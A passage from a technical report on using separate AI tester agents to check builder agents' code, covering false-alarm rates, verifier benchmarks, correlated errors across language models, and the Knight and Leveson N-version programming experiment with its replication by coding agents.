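| Two-phase | 8.9% | 0.7% | 14 | 8 |
| Two-phase, GPT-5.5 | 7.0% | 2.3% | 4 | 0 |

The two-phase Claude tester had the lowest genuine false-alarm rate but blocked the most releases, while GPT-5.5 had the highest rate and blocked none. This can happen partly because the rate comes from running the tests on the reference program, whereas the gate runs them on the builder's program. The two programs can behave differently without either being wrong where the specification leaves a choice open.

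A single reference can therefore also hide a false alarm. After Sion and April removed every test that failed on the reference, the two-phase Claude tester still blocked two correct programs. Its tests required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. The specification doesn't cover such passwords, but the reference happened to accept them, so the tests looked valid.

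The builder's own tests blocked nothing. The builder never produced a faulty program, so the experiment can't show how many each gate would have stopped.

### What limits the experiment

The services are small, and most of the faults were easy to detect. In the loan service, the builder's tests and all three Claude testers detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so there was almost no difference to measure. The main result depends on the 12 faults where the results differed.

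Besides its separate conversation, the two-phase tester had two other advantages over the builder. It used about 126,000 extra tokens, and it was shown which mutants its tests had missed. The builder received neither the mutants nor a matching budget to improve its tests. The tester without the source received no mutants and still did better than the builder, but it also used extra tokens. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for adding a second round of testing than for giving that round to a separate agent.

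The comparison between providers involves only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it is a weaker tester or because it worked less, as it used little more than half as many tokens. The result doesn't show that testers from other providers are generally less useful.

Real bugs may also be harder to catch than seeded ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review hardware designs by reading the code. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs, mostly written by language models, but only 9 of 504 automatically inserted ones. Mahmud suggests that an inserted bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code written to look right. This explanation applies less to black-box testers, which don't read the code. Still, a 95% detection rate for seeded faults may overstate the share of a builder's real mistakes that a tester would find.

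### VerifierBench and other tests of agents' checks

Sion and April's genuine false-alarm rates are low, but other studies found that agents often reject correct work. *VerifierBench*, by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution to a task. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing records in simulated services such as a bank or shop, and repairing code. The researchers then tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

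The benchmark's main score adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected, then subtracts 100. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that rejects everything scores 0.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
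| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |

These are the four highest scores in a common harness. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best result overall, at 66.2. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The gap was widest on tasks that changed records, where the average model accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions.

Checkers that rejected every solution to their task produced between 88% and 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. One bad condition is enough to make a checker reject everything. For a shop task involving three office items, a checker identified the items by keywords but left out "headphones", so it found only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

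Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers to find out why the agents had missed the faults. Eight of the agents had never seen their checker accept a valid solution, in some cases because they had used up their testing budget. The other eight had tried only solutions that the checker's faulty condition allowed. For example, one checker rejected any repair to the plotting library Matplotlib that changed a folder containing its 3D code, but the agent's sample repairs all changed other files. Trying one valid solution would have exposed the faults in the first group, but finding those in the second requires valid solutions that differ in ways the task permits.

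Zhong and colleagues included such alternatives in SpecGuardBench's full set of 291 requirements. When the four agents could see a correct program, their checks detected 65–82% of the violations, but for 15–27% of the requirements the checks rejected at least one correct program. At most 63% of the checks judged every program correctly.

In Cuadron and Gupta's study, four models wrote whole test suites from the specifications of changes to real projects, and only 30–56% of the suites accepted the correct human-written program. These suites raised false alarms more often than the individual tests counted by Sion and April, but the rates aren't directly comparable because one bad test makes a whole suite reject a correct program. If each test in a suite of 50 had a 2% chance of error, only 36% of suites would contain no false alarm.

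The software that judges the checkers can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and discarded 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

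## Errors that builder and tester share

A tester with its own conversation and no access to the source can still repeat the builder's mistake, because both agents work from the same specification, often with the same or similar models. Tao and colleagues stress that their test and repair agents are independent in what they can see and change, but not statistically. Errors are statistically independent only if the tester is no more likely to go wrong where the builder went wrong than anywhere else. Establishing this requires measuring the agents' errors, since inspecting the harness can only confirm that their contexts are separate.

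### Where shared errors come from

| Source | How both agents can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous specification | It allows refunds "within 14 days", and both agents count from the order when the company meant the delivery |
| Wrong specification | It states that prices include tax when they don't, so a faithful test confirms the wrong total |
| Common training data | Both learned from public code that treats every fourth year as a leap year |
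| Same model | Two fresh conversations tend to settle on the same reading and the same algorithm |
| Similar prompts | Both prompts contain the same example, and neither agent looks beyond it |
| Shared tools | Both convert currencies with the same library, which rounds incorrectly |
| Hard inputs | Both forget that a clock change makes one day 23 hours long |

Sion and April expect two agents running the same model to share some errors even in separate conversations, because they have the same training data and tendencies. A different model may read an ambiguous sentence differently, but it can't correct a specification that is clear and wrong. A faulty library can also mislead both agents if they use it, whichever models they run.

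In 28.5% of failed finite element runs, the checks shared the code's error. One agent wrote both the code and the checks, so this figure doesn't measure how often a separate tester would repeat the error.

### How many errors escape

Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder gets requirement *x* wrong, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the tester then misses the error. An error on *x* escapes with probability *b*(*x*)*m*(*x*). If every requirement counts equally, the escape rate is the average of this product, written E[*bm*]. The covariance of *b* and *m* is by definition E[*bm*] − E[*b*]E[*m*], so

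E[*bm*] = E[*b*]E[*m*] + Cov(*b*, *m*)

Multiplying the two average rates gives only the first term. The covariance is positive if the tester tends to be weak on the requirements where the builder is weak, and negative if it tends to be strong on them.

Suppose a specification has 1,000 requirements, of which 100 are hard.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
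| Chance that the builder errs | 4% | 64% | 10% |
| Chance that the tester misses the error | 10% | 70% | 16% |
| Expected builder errors | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Expected escaped errors | 3.6 | 44.8 | 48.4 |

The expected number of escaped errors is 48.4. If builder errors and tester misses were independent, it would be 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.16 = 16. The covariance between them adds the other 32.4. The tester's 16% miss rate is an average over all requirements, but the builder makes most of its errors on the hard ones, so the tester misses 48% of the builder's actual errors. A team that seeded one fault per requirement would measure a 16% miss rate and expect a third of the true number of escapes.

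Context separation helps by lowering *m*(*x*). Suppose a tester that had read the builder's notes would miss 30% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, letting 68.4 errors escape. Hiding the notes would prevent 20 of these escapes, but the remaining 48.4 would still be three times the number expected under independence.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority output is used. Some engineers proposed testing critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. A tester that works out expected results from the specification relies on the same assumption as these methods, that parties working separately won't make the same mistake.

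In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

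The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

To test independence, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of program *i*. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The chance *P*₁ that exactly one program fails follows in the same way, which leaves *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁ for two or more. If *K* is the number of inputs on which at least two programs fail, then over *n* inputs

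*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

measures how far *K* lies from its expected value, in standard deviations. The published failure rates imply about 127 joint failures under independence. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which gave *z* = 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by computing the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at one end of the line and 180° if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. A tester that also forgot the 180° case would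 expect the wrong answer and pass both programs.

The students' backgrounds don't explain the overlap, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson say an ambiguous specification doesn't explain it either, since they had revised theirs after an earlier experiment. But the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and didn't claim that N-version programming was useless.

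### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed the result on a casual development process, inadequate testing and a small classroom problem. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

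Knight and Leveson replied that the test should be whether programs fail on the same input, not how many identical faults they contain. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had caused joint failures. They found no published test of independence in the UCLA work. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

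The *Reply* is one side's account, but it cites evidence that answers the main objection. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which Kelly took part, used a development process close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

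Knight and Leveson also mention a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, which found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests are prone to the same errors as programmers. A tester agent may likewise share the builder's errors.

### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can fail together. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

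E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

This is the escape formula with the same function in place of both *b* and *m*, so the covariance becomes a variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if *θ* is the same for practically every input. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if practically all inputs are equally hard. With the builder's error rates from the example (4% and 64%), two such programs would both fail on 4.24% of the requirements, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

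Two fresh conversations with one model are like two programmers picked from the same population. Each conversation is a new attempt, but the same requirements are hard in both.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the extra term is the covariance of the two functions, which can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains that this is possible because what is difficult with one method may be easy with another. The model doesn't identify which methods differ in this way. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the actual dependence between versions has to be assessed, and that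 this is hard.

### Why a more diverse tester can catch less

The escape rate depends on the tester's average miss rate as well as the covariance. The table uses the same builder as the example and changes only the tester.

| Tester | Misses on easy requirements | Misses on hard requirements | Average miss rate | Escapes if independent | Added by covariance | Total escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
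| Original | 10% | 70% | 16% | 16 | +32.4 | 48.4 |
| Equally good on everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Best where the builder is worst | 30% | 10% | 28% | 28 | −10.8 | 17.2 |
| Independent but weak | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The tester with a 28% average miss rate lets through the fewest errors because it is strong where the builder is weak. The weak tester in the last row lets through more errors than the original, even though it has no covariance with the builder. A tester with zero covariance would have to miss fewer than 48.4% of errors to do better than the original.

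Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, observed a similar trade-off in language models. They had 15 open models judge whether the same claims were true, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

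*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, then 9.8% of false claims get past both. If a less similar model that accepts 30% of false claims replaces one of them, that share rises to 10.8%, even though the correlation falls to 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' judgments of fixed claims from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models were wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a model's company is a poor guide to how well it will complement another model. Judging fixed claims is also much simpler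 than testing software, so these percentages won't apply to a builder and a tester.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
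|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both answer a question wrongly, they would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance even without a common origin, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

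Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

Results from law are more extreme. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. A model's confidence may not reveal such shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in an exploratory sample of 46 questions, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were both confident in the wrong answers they shared.

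Programs show the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The study kept programs that passed three basic tests, then compared which further tests each one failed. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%.

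On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals such as a grid's dimensions to judge whether values on it were connected, and ignored how the values were arranged. The models were mostly small or old, so newer ones would probably fail less often, but their failures wouldn't necessarily be more independent.

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted the error patterns of models and people. The models' errors clustered tightly, while human errors spread widely. This may be partly because many people wrote the human programs and only a few models wrote the others. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, models' programs also did substantially better on tests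 the models had written than on the official ones.

More tests of the same kind can't fully make up for this. If detections have an average correlation *ρ*, Ma and colleagues estimate that *n* tests are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/*ρ*. If each test has a 5% chance of exposing a fault, a hundred independent tests have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. With a correlation of 0.05, any number of tests is equivalent to at most 20 independent ones, so the chance levels off at about 64%.

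### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, including many pairs from different agents or in different languages.

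Most of the failures came from the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) covers them all. If the given radius is 6, the faulty program wrongly rejects the points.

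A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which did not make clear how to measure certain angles. Two methods that agree in exact arithmetic gave different results when a tolerance applied to borderline cases.

Ron and colleagues also let every possible trio of programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed. Voting eliminated the unusual errors, such as those of one program that failed 10,469 times on its own, but it couldn't correct the common error, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. None of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any input, so choosing a good builder would have worked better than voting among many.

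### Trying another model

Using a different model is the easiest remedy, and it helps somewhat. On the contest problems used by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with only 24% for five programs from one model. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. However, no pair of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS.

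The evidence from separate testers is also mixed. Sion and April's tester from another provider found fewer faults, and the gain from Hamdi and colleagues' pairings depended heavily on which model was the builder. A team should therefore compare possible testers on real mistakes its own builder has made. Seeded faults can show that a tester is weak, but they may not resemble the builder's own mistakes.

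### Testing by another method

A tester can also avoid the calculation that misled the builder. For the circle problem, it can choose a centre and radius first, then place three points inside that circle. The program must accept the points for that radius, and the tester never has to compute the smallest circle. For the line problem, it can check that changing the order of the three points does not change the answer, which is a metamorphic relation. This check could expose the fault even if the tester had never thought of the 180° case.

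This is close to Littlewood and Miller's idea, but there is little direct evidence of how much it lowers the covariance between agents. The method also has to suit the fault. For example, reordering the points would not reveal the fault in a program that always reports that they lie on a line.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one was true. If both models accepted both claims, they must have shared an error. On three datasets, 8–37% of the claims both models accepted were false, and this check could prove an error in at least 2–11%. The check can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they misread a specification in the same way.

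### Bringing in outside data and human judgment

Expected results that no model produced can keep the tester from repeating the builder's errors. They might come from an expert's worked examples, records of real transactions or an older system. Ma and colleagues had a model design tests using correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Human reference programs supplied the expected outputs. The tests caught about 91% of the incorrect programs, but they caught every incorrect program for only a third of the problems. Most new products have no such archive, though a team can save its past bugs and customer complaints.

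Human review of the specification can catch errors that testing against it cannot. For example, a person who knows the business can see that the 14 days should run from delivery. The reviewer's answer goes to both agents, so a wrong answer becomes a new shared error. Including an example with its expected result makes such a mistake easier to spot. Knight and Leveson's programmers shared errors despite a carefully revised specification, so review should also include examples for requirements that are clear but hard to implement.

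Feedback from use can reveal errors that everyone missed earlier, including wrong assumptions about the environment. Sion and April turn incidents in production into new guarantees or open questions for the tester. How soon a fault is found depends on how often it appears and whether anybody notices. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million, like the common one in the agents' missile programs, would appear about once in 2,400 uses. It would appear about four times on the first day in a payment service with 10,000 payments a day, but would take about four months on average to appear in a tool used 20 times a day. A customer who is charged twice will probably complain, but an engineer may never notice that a calculated stress is 4% too high.
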